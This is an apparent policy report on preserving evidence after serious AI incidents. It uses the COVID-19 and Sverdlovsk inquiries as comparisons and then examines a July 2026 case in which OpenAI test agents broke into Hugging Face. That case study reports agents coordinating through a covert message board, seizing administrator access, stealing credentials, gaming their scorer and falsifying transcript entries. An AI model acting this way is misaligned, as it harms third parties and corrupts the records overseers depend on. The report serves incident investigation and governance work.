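# Evidence preservation duties agreed in advance for investigating serious AI incidents

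## Why evidence duties have to be agreed before an incident

An evidence preservation duty requires whoever holds records about an AI system to keep specified evidence unaltered once a serious incident occurs, so that outsiders can find out what happened. Governments or companies agree on the rule in advance. It covers grave incidents, such as an AI system breaking into other people's computers or helping someone make a weapon. The duty falls first on the developer, the company that trained the model, even if it never released the model. It can also apply to a cloud provider that rented out the chips or a firm that built a product on the model.

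Preservation means keeping evidence as it was. It is easily confused with reporting, which means telling someone, usually a regulator, that something has gone wrong, and with investigation, which means finding the cause. A company can report an incident promptly and still lose the evidence if its servers delete old logs every thirty days and nobody turns the deletion off. An investigator who arrives after that has little besides interviews to work from. Preservation is also less demanding for the company, which can do it without explaining the incident or accepting blame for it.

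A working duty needs both standing retention and an incident hold. Standing retention means keeping certain records for a set period, whether or not anything has happened. An incident hold is an order to stop deleting or altering records once someone suspects an incident, and it can only save what standing retention has kept until then. The custodian is the person or body that physically holds the preserved evidence and answers for it. The chain of custody is the record of who held or handled each item, when, and what they did to it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which sets out a process for examining AI systems after an incident, defines preservation as keeping evidence in a state whose integrity someone can demonstrate and documenting everyone who handled it.

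### The four kinds of AI evidence

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser, breaks into a hospital's network. Investigators would want the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. With a copy of the weights, they could run the model, give it access to a similar network and watch what it does. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and investigators would need the one that was running on the day of the break-in.

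They would also want logs, especially transcripts. A transcript records the inputs, written reasoning, actions and results of one agent's run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends separate logs for every component of an agent, since a filter or a piece of connecting code may have contributed to the failure. It also lists the complete inputs to the model among the information needed to reconstruct an incident.

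Training records are the data, settings, code and logs that show how the developer made the model. In the hospital case, they might show that training had rewarded the agent for getting past login screens. Compute records show which chips ran which jobs, when and for how long, so investigators can use them to check the other records. For example, if the transcripts cover forty agents but the chips were running four hundred, some transcripts are missing.

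### The argument for agreeing in advance

Before an incident, a company or a government does not know whether it will be the accused or the victim. A rule that opens its records also opens everyone else's, so what it might lose in one role it might gain in the other. Write *a* for its chance of being the accused and *v* for its chance of being the victim. Write *c* for the cost of opening its own records and *b* for the benefit of seeing someone else's. Leaving aside the storage bill, the rule is worth accepting when

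*v* × *b* > *a* × *c*

If *a* and *v* are equal, this only requires that *b* exceed *c*. After an incident, the accused party's *a* is 1 and its *v* is 0, at least for that incident. The left side is then zero, so a party that would have signed before the incident no longer has a selfish reason to sign.

After an incident, the company holding the records can read them before anyone else does. If the records clear the company, it has a reason to publish them, so outsiders tend to treat a refusal as an admission of fault. That inference is weak, because an innocent company also has trade secrets, customers' private messages and security weaknesses to protect. But because of this suspicion, asking one named company for its transcripts after a disaster sounds like an accusation. A request under a rule that applies after every incident sounds much less accusatory.

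The argument weakens when one party expects to be accused more often than the others. A developer that expects to be accused nine times for every time it is the victim should sign only if *b* is more than nine times *c*. The developer with the most widely used model may well be in that position, and so may a country that hosts most of the leading developers. A country with no leading developer could be a victim but would almost never be the accused, so it would sign nearly anything, and its signature is not much of a concession.

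Two considerations make agreement more likely. A party that often faces suspicion but is usually innocent gains a lot from records that can clear it, so for that party *c* is sometimes negative. The roles are also less fixed than they look. In July 2026, one AI company's agents broke into the systems of another, Hugging Face. Where neither consideration is enough, reciprocity will not produce an agreement, and legislators or large customers would have to impose the duty.

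One drawback of agreeing early is that a company may record less if it knows it must keep whatever it records. Drafters therefore have to specify which records companies must create, as well as forbidding deletion. They also have to guess which records will matter years later, in a field that changes quickly.

### What the search for the origin of COVID-19 lost

No AI incident has yet produced a dispute over evidence as long as the one over the origins of COVID-19, where negotiations over access began after the outbreak and moved slowly. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) called for a search for the source in May 2020, China and WHO agreed the terms in July, and an international team reached Wuhan in January 2021. The team spent 28 days there but worked jointly with its Chinese colleagues for only 14 of them,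 one member explained at WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021). In 2024, WHO published its general framework for investigating the origins of new pathogens.

Some evidence about the origins of COVID-19 was lost within days. Chinese authorities closed the Huanan seafood market, where many early patients had worked or shopped, on 1 January 2020 and disinfected it. In the *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), WHO's scientific advisory group judged it likely that many animals had already left the market by then, so nobody traced or sampled them. The 457 animals that officials did test were all negative, but they included few of the species known to catch the virus. Disinfecting the market was a sensible public health measure that probably also destroyed evidence, and an AI developer acting in good faith could do the same by patching or withdrawing a dangerous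 model. An incident hold therefore has to take effect within hours, alongside containment, and the developer has to copy the affected systems before repairing them.

According to the working paper *Investigation into Wuhan Institute of Virology Pathogen Databases* (2021), the institute's main virus database went offline on 12 September 2019. This was almost three months before the first known cases of COVID-19, so an order triggered by the outbreak would have come too late to keep the database open. Yuan Zhiming, who directs the biosafety laboratory in Wuhan, gave the institute's reasons at a press conference in Beijing in July 2021. His remarks are translated in *Wuhan Institute of Virology was under cyberattack*, published in Pekingnology, a newsletter by a journalist at the state news agency Xinhua. According to that translation, he said that the institute's website and staff email accounts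 had been heavily attacked. He added that the database was an unfinished framework, that staff still shared it internally, and that scientists usually open such data after publishing papers on it. CGTN (2021), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the institute set no date for reopening it.

The security reason may be true, but nobody outside the institute can check it or whether the files are relevant to the pandemic. Outsiders have certainly lost access. If the institute had routinely deposited a sealed copy with a second custodian, it could have taken its website down without raising doubts about its reason.

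Some sequences from early patients show the value of a second copy more clearly. In March 2020, researchers at Wuhan University deposited partial virus sequences in the Sequence Read Archive, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health. The archive withdrew them in June at the researchers' request. Bloom (2021), in *Recovery of Deleted Deep Sequencing Data*, found the deleted files on Google's cloud servers and used them to reconstruct partial sequences of 13 viruses.

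The submitters had told the archive that the data were hard to access, and that they were updating them and had submitted them to another website. Bloom disputes each of these reasons in a later article, *The Data are Insufficient to Confidently Root the SARS-CoV-2 Phylogenetic Tree*. Chinese officials later gave another explanation: the journal that published the study had cut the paragraph describing the data, so the researchers thought the archive no longer needed to hold them. According to Pekingnology, an editor at the journal confirmed to the New York Times that it had deleted the statement by mistake. Bloom considers the two explanations incompatible.

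The sequences later turned out to be less important than they had seemed. *A Critical Reexamination of Recovered SARS-CoV-2 Sequencing Data* (Débarre and Hensel, 2025) dated the samples to 30 January 2020, later than hundreds of other sequences, which makes them poor evidence about how the pandemic began. Scientists could debate this because a copy had survived, by luck, outside the control of the people who had asked for the deletion. Without that copy, the deletion would still look like the removal of important evidence.

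### Raw data and terms of access

The WHO team received a great deal of material in Wuhan, much of it already processed. Chinese reviewers had searched the files of about 76,000 patients for cases earlier than December and found none. But they had used a strict definition of the disease, which required signs of pneumonia on a lung scan, and WHO's advisory group pointed out that this inevitably missed milder cases. The joint team recommended going through the files again. Investigators need the original files when their question differs from the one a summary was written to answer.

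The swabs from the market are a clearer example. Chinese scientists collected them in January 2020, and the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention released the full genetic data in 2023. When outside scientists reanalysed the data, they found DNA from raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals in stalls where swabs had also picked up the virus. They could not confirm the bat and pangolin DNA that the Chinese team had reported. The advisory group calls this reanalysis the most compelling evidence so far for a possible spillover from animals. Similarly, an AI company's incident report may be entirely honest and still leave out a line from the transcripts that matters to someone else.

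Peter Ben Embarek, who led the team in Wuhan, told reporters that it had struggled to get raw data in some areas. He cited laws against sharing private details with outsiders, especially abroad, and thought most countries would have raised the same obstacle. He also cited the work of extracting records from hundreds of health centres and the lack of time to get authorisations. The team did not fully audit the Wuhan laboratories and relied largely on conversations with their staff and managers.

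Four years later, WHO's advisory group still had not received much of what it wanted. The missing material included more than 500 virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan and where they came from, and staff health records and biosafety documents from two laboratories in the city. China declined the requests for audits and staff interviews, proposed that investigators look at laboratories in other countries, and in April 2025 declared the work on its territory finished. The group disagreed. It found that the available evidence favours an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident.

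Other countries besides China also held material back. The United States did not give WHO the data behind its intelligence assessments, and Germany replied that its report was still in preparation. WHO (2025) appealed to China and any other country with information to be open about it.

An earlier agreement could have dealt with the practical obstacles. Lawyers and engineers can solve problems with privacy law, authorisations and extraction in a year without an emergency, but not during a two-week visit. The terms could have included managed access, which is inspection under negotiated limits that let inspectors answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. A government that turns down requests for years might also break a promise, but if China had still refused, it would have been breaking a specific commitment, and WHO's right to ask would no longer have been in dispute.

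### Sverdlovsk and the value of a separate holder

In spring 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, and the number of victims remains uncertain. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while *The sepsis model* cites an analysis that estimated about 250 cases and 100 deaths.

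Pathologists later examined tissue preserved from the autopsies of 41 of the dead, the largest group of anthrax cases with such data according to *Does Bacillus anthracis Lethal Toxin Directly Depress Myocardial Function?*. They found extensive infection of the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, which fits inhaled spores and is hard to reconcile with bad meat. This evidence helped settle the cause, but only many years after the deaths.

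The specimens remained useful for questions that nobody could have tested in 1979. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* describes how scientists sequenced the bacterium from two victims' tissue, although only about 1.2% of the genetic fragments they read came from it. They found no trace of cloning tools or added toxins. They could not rule out a mixture of strains, because the other specimens held too little DNA.

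The KGB could reach the hospital files, but the tissue outlasted them. Evidence therefore has to have a second custodian whom the first cannot instruct, because a single order could delete both the original and a backup held under the same management.

### Where the comparison with biology fails

Every test on a tissue sample uses some of it up, so chemical weapons inspectors have to divide their samples among laboratories. Digital evidence can be copied exactly, which makes it easy to keep several copies of the logs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Anyone with the original hash can therefore check that a copy is faithful. But logs are also easy to fake, and a hash can't reveal edits made before it was first calculated.

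Outbreaks also scatter evidence widely. Researchers looking for early spread of the coronavirus could test stored blood in Wuhan, sewage in Italy and patients' swabs in France, even if one institution withheld its data. By contrast, most of the evidence about an AI incident sits on private servers, much of it with the developer whose conduct is in question. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that firms building on a model may be unable to adequately monitor what users feed into it. Some customers have zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of their use, so there may be nothing to preserve. Preserving evidence also raises privacy problems, as it does in medicine, because logs hold users' own words and attackers can sometimes recover identities from data that a company has pseudonymised.

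Investigators can rerun an AI model, unlike the first weeks of a pandemic, but this advantage is smaller than it sounds. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* stresses that AI behaviour varies from run to run, so even a perfectly preserved model may not repeat what it did. A provider may also quietly update or retire the model before an investigator gets to it. The paper proposes a form of attestation, which is signed evidence of which software or model was running. It would tie the observed behaviour to a particular model version, its settings, the outside documents it was drawing on and the conditions in which the provider was running it. Without those details, investigators who had the weights might still test the model under the wrong conditions.

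The last difference makes preservation harder. Virus samples are also dangerous to store, but a competitor would pay far more for a copy of a leading model's weights, and a thief could run that copy without the developer's safeguards. The Wuhan institute cited cyberattacks as its reason for closing a database of virus records. A developer could make the same argument about its weights much more convincingly, and it would often be right. This is a reason to treat weights separately from logs when deciding where to keep copies, since the rule that protects transcripts from deletion could, if applied to weights, give a thief a second place to steal them from.

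## What happened to the evidence after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents have to find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI had tried to seal the agents off from the internet and from one another. Perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave each other messages on the package server, an internal system that supplied them with software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into its production systems, took credentials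 and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which puts the model in a gap in EU law. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

METR is a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the same day. METR's team did not see it beforehand or check its claims. OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers. Much of the timeline therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements.

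### The package server, 5 and 6 July

Agents had been leaving notes on the package server since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI says it then took the server offline, "preserved its storage" and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after responders opened a security incident.

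METR reports that on 6 July OpenAI switched to a newly initialised server. OpenAI told METR that the switch wiped the cache, where the agents stored their messages, and erased everything on the board.

Both statements come from OpenAI, one of them through METR. OpenAI's report quotes a message that an agent left on 12 May, so some record of the earlier board survived. But METR's team saw only one transcript from before the switch, and no board messages posted between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI assured the team that no critical step towards the attack took place in that interval.

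Those messages may help explain where the internal model's behaviour came from, because OpenAI trained the model while the earlier board was open. OpenAI could settle what survives by giving investigators an inventory of the storage it preserved on 5 July, listing each item's copy date and hash. A duty that only requires a company to "preserve" a system leaves the same doubt, because outsiders can't tell afterwards which parts the company kept.

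OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or how much it mattered. The company reported the server flaw to the server's maker and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had started a new board on the rebuilt server.

### Detection and repair, 19 and 20 July

Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's table of events lists the deletion at 17:11 of temporary workloads and storage that agents had created, but it is unclear from the table whether staff or the agents deleted them. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37.

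On 20 July, OpenAI copied the message board. The copy held about 20 million files and directories. Roughly 1.2 million of these began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages, and most were fragments of larger files. Put back together, they made up the 70,000 messages and files that METR's team analysed.

This copy was made after agents had gained administrator access to the machines running the server, so they could already have altered or deleted messages. METR found several attempts to do so in the transcripts it had, all apparently unsuccessful, and considers it unlikely that agents materially changed the board. But it had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents had the most control. Regular copies on a machine the agents couldn't reach would have reduced this uncertainty.

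OpenAI's repairs also changed the systems involved. Responders shut down six workloads that the models had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. They erased and reinstalled the machines that they knew agents had compromised, and started to rebuild the whole cluster along with its database and storage. OpenAI saved copies of files that agents had stored with an outside service before removing them from it. In its description of the response, OpenAI does not mention copying the compromised machines before erasing them.

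Reimaging, like the disinfection of the Huanan market, was a reasonable precaution that may have destroyed evidence. A compromised machine can hold local logs, leftover programs and the contents of its memory. Hugging Face also rebuilt its compromised machines, and a preservation duty that covered only the developer would not apply to them.

### The weights and the attorneys general

By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the internal model and closely related models. On 25 July it stopped all remaining training and use of the internal model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

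The delay over the last checkpoint suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of where copies of the model were running, or did not find one quickly. A developer that keeps such a list at all times could carry out an incident hold on weights within hours.

The weights may be the best preserved evidence in the case, but outsiders have not been able to use them. METR's team could run experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol but could not query the internal model, which accounted for nearly all the attackers. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This is good security, but it also means that nobody outside the company has tested whether the model would do the same thing again in a similar situation. A duty to keep weights therefore needs a separate rule about who may run them and where.

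On 3 August, 21 days after the last attack on Hugging Face, fifteen US state attorneys general asked for the evidence to be kept. OpenAI had replaced the first package server four weeks earlier and reimaged machines two weeks earlier. The request could still protect the transcripts, the weights and the copy of the message board, but it came too late for anything OpenAI had erased during repairs.

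### How records at two companies linked the events

Hugging Face had plenty of evidence about the attack before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events and an attacker that was clearly an AI system, but the company could not tell which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its own data.

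The link between OpenAI and the intrusion emerged on 20 July. While tracing its agents' activity, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved from the outside storage service. It asked Hugging Face to revoke them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same account at the storage service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

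Matching credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, since more than one attacker can find the same leaked password. The matching server address and storage account are much harder to explain as coincidence. All these matches depended on exact identifiers, so if OpenAI had deleted the files from the storage account without copying them, or if Hugging Face had kept only a summary of its logs, the two companies might have kept investigating what they thought were separate incidents.

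Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to it. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. In a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it explains that the agents had taken over a rented computing environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. While fighting off the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that environment and matched them to its own to compile the list of actions.

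So a third party held logs that were an important part of the record, and Hugging Face obtained them by acting quickly. A rule that applied only to the developer and the victim would not have protected those logs.

Hugging Face's timeline also shows the limits of investigating from records of actions alone. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR, whose transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, concluded that many agents already believed their tasks were impossible, so they mostly hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked and then trick it. METR's explanation is probably better, because it could read what the agents wrote as they decided to join in. But written reasoning is not a perfect guide to why a model acts, and METR relied on AI systems to find and summarise most of it.

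### What METR and Redwood received

OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms on 29 July. The researchers planned a single visit of two days and ended up making three.

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, they started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and the full copy of the board, which arrived late on the final day. In their first draft they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial extra time, and chose to go ahead with the existing set and a clear statement of its limits.

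The researchers returned on 5 and 6 August with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. This gap arose even though everyone, as far as anyone can tell, had acted in good faith.

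For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the address of the main message board. It found 1,196, which brought the total to about 1,300 after removing duplicates from the combined set. The researchers repeated their test on 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and another six to a particular agent. METR concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about five percentage points either way.

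The larger set of transcripts changed the findings. After the second visit, the team was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. Once it had nearly all the transcripts, it could see who had written and read each message and follow the agents' joint projects from day to day.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, also contained false entries, where an agent had made the record differ from what happened. An earlier search for deception had missed these. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents appeared to be trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, but an unredacted transcript can still contain false entries made by the company's own agents.

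METR's tracing test is worth copying. The board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately, so comparing them reveals gaps in either one. But the test can't detect agents that never wrote to the main board. Some agents used other channels, including other parts of the package server and outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages passing through the server, and METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully.

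Some evidence was incomplete from the start, and an incident hold would not have recovered the missing parts. When an agent's computing environment restarted, the most recent part of its transcript was lost. METR estimates that this removed 3 to 4% of activity. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had evidently written but could not remember sending. An unknown share of the transcripts also end early.

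The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI supplied. The estimates were good enough for a day-by-day account but less reliable for establishing who did something first. In one case, an apparent falsification seemed to predate the message board, and METR suspected an error in the timing or order of the transcript.

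Three people could not read all this in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the team handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of computing credits and agreed to switch off filters that had been blocking the work. But Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that its analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that its analysis agents had misled it.

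The commercial models Hugging Face first tried refused to process records of the attack, so it used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. Access terms for a large AI incident therefore have to provide files, computing power and an analysis model, ideally one that played no part in the incident.

### Terms set by the company under investigation

OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and the team investigated seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. The terms excluded the message boards in May, the takeover of OpenAI's own systems that lasted until 19 July, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

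OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR was free to describe the general terms. OpenAI limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in METR's private report. It also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

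METR nevertheless calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations, with good reason. OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the team back when the data proved inadequate. It also let METR publish the weaknesses of the evidence in detail, which is how they became publicly known.

Several members of Congress were much less satisfied. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led dozens of colleagues in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security failures. OpenAI replied on 31 August by pointing to its conference talk, its blog post and the METR investigation, among other material. Casar called the response insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested (Casar, 2026). He also said he was deeply concerned about the investigation's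 limited scope (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate's disaster management subcommittee, opened an inquiry with a letter dated 9 September. According to Deccan Chronicle, he wrote that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and had been reckless to continue testing after detecting the agents' behaviour. He asked for documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent his own letter that day, with a deadline of 24 September. TechSpot reported that he asked about restrictions on the independent investigators.

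Hawley's complaint and METR's statement about redactions are compatible. METR judged whether the redactions affected its answers to seven questions about how agents behaved. A senator deciding whether OpenAI was careless needs to know what staff understood on 27 June and 5 July and why testing resumed, and the terms kept METR away from most of that information. Casar's demand is harder to meet in full because the raw logs contain stolen credentials and working attack methods. Publishing them would create new risks, though OpenAI could show them to investigators under managed access.

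At a hearing of Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about such incidents, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*), alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate oversight. The lawsuit may bring out more evidence than the letters did, because a court can order a defendant to hand over records.

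METR's team came by invitation. METR wrote that it was conscious its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a right of access would not have to worry about future invitations. That is a better argument for a binding duty than any suspicion that OpenAI hid something, for which METR found no evidence in the transcripts.

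The table lists what became of the main evidence.

| Evidence | Outcome | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of the first package server | Unverifiable | OpenAI says it preserved the storage on 5 July; outsiders have no inventory of it |
| Agents' messages on that server | Reported lost, at least in part | METR reports that the switch on 6 July erased the board; some record survives, since OpenAI quotes a message from May |
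| Messages on the rebuilt server | Kept, but copied late | OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained the power to alter it |
| Transcripts, 7 to 13 July | Mostly kept | They cover a bit over 90% of activity on the main board; about 7% contain false entries |
| Times of individual actions | Missing from the transcripts | METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times |
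| Compromised machines at OpenAI | Unverifiable | OpenAI reimaged them and does not mention copying them first |
| Weights of the internal model | Kept | OpenAI locked them down by 23 July; METR could not run the model |
| Further checkpoint of the same family | Late | OpenAI found it on 29 July |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Kept | They helped to link the break-in to OpenAI |
| Agents' logs at the Modal customer | Partly recovered | Hugging Face retrieved some of them while stopping the attack |
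| Attorneys general's preservation request | Late | It came on 3 August, 21 days after the last attack on Hugging Face |

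## What current law already requires companies to keep

OpenAI probably broke no law written for AI when it switched to a new package server on 6 July 2026, reportedly erasing the agents' messages. The European Union and three US states have adopted laws on advanced models, but these mostly require companies to report incidents and describe their safety practices. The EU rules that require companies to keep logs cover other kinds of systems and do not apply yet. General litigation rules go further, but they apply only once a company expects a legal dispute.

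### Logs and documents for high-risk systems in the EU

The most detailed record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or works as part of a medical device. These duties apply to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and to the deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work.

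| Article | Who must comply | Requirement | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep technical documentation, quality management records and the declaration that the system meets the rules | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs it controls | At least six months |
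| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs it controls | At least six months |

The six-month periods are minimums, and companies must choose a period that suits the system's purpose. But data protection law can override the minimum, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. Deployers must also tell the provider first if a serious incident occurs, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, notes that the Act doesn't define the "lifetime" in Article 12 in years, and takes it to end when the company decommissions the system.

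Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The provider of an AI agent could arguably comply without logging the agent's written reasoning, the kind of evidence METR needed to explain why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

These four articles create standing retention duties, but none requires companies to keep records longer after an incident. If a system causes harm in January, the provider could delete that month's logs in July while investigators are still deciding what to request, unless another rule or an order prevents it. A company that breaches the articles risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

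All four duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus postponed them. This amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In the adopted text, the Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their national authorities.

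Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool that a company starts selling in November 2027 and never redesigns may therefore never have to keep logs under the Act.

### The rule against altering a system before telling the authorities

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Paragraph 6 comes closer to a preservation duty. Until the provider has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes (European Commission, *Article 73*, online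 text).

Article 73 of the EU AI Act bars providers from altering an AI system in a way that may affect later evaluation of an incident's causes before they inform the authorities. The wording comes almost word for word from Article 89 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which protects "the device or a sample of the batch concerned". If an implant fails, the manufacturer may have to cut it open to find the fault, and nobody can repeat that examination. Telling the authorities first gives them a chance to object or send their own expert. The Medical Device Regulation still governs most incidents involving AI in medical devices, because Article 73 limits its own reporting duty for those devices to breaches of fundamental rights.

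The rule is weaker when applied to software. It restricts only investigations, so a provider that patches a dangerous system to protect the public could argue that it was making a repair and didn't need to tell anyone first. The rule also protects only the system, not logs or the machines the system ran on. Paragraph 6 doesn't require the provider to wait for an answer after informing the authorities. These limits make sense for an implant, which a laboratory cannot copy, but a rule for AI could require providers to copy the system before every change.

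It is also uncertain whether the rule binds anyone yet. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). Until December 2027, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

The penalty depends on who enforces the rule. Article 73 is not on the Act's main list of offences, so each member state normally sets its own fine. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, sole charge of some systems. For those systems, the office can impose the standard fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover even for breaches that are not on the list.

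### Incidents involving general-purpose models in the EU

Chatbots and agents usually run on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The AI Act has separate rules for these models. They bind any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking it since 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not change.

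Article 55 does not specify which evidence to keep, and the European Commission (2025) left these models out of its draft guidance on Article 73. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives the details for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories, including OpenAI, can cite it as a way of meeting their obligations, but signing does not create a legal presumption that they have complied.

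Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The final report includes the chain of events and a root cause analysis, with the model's relevant inputs and outputs. If a signatory doesn't yet know something, it records the gap and reports what it does know, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

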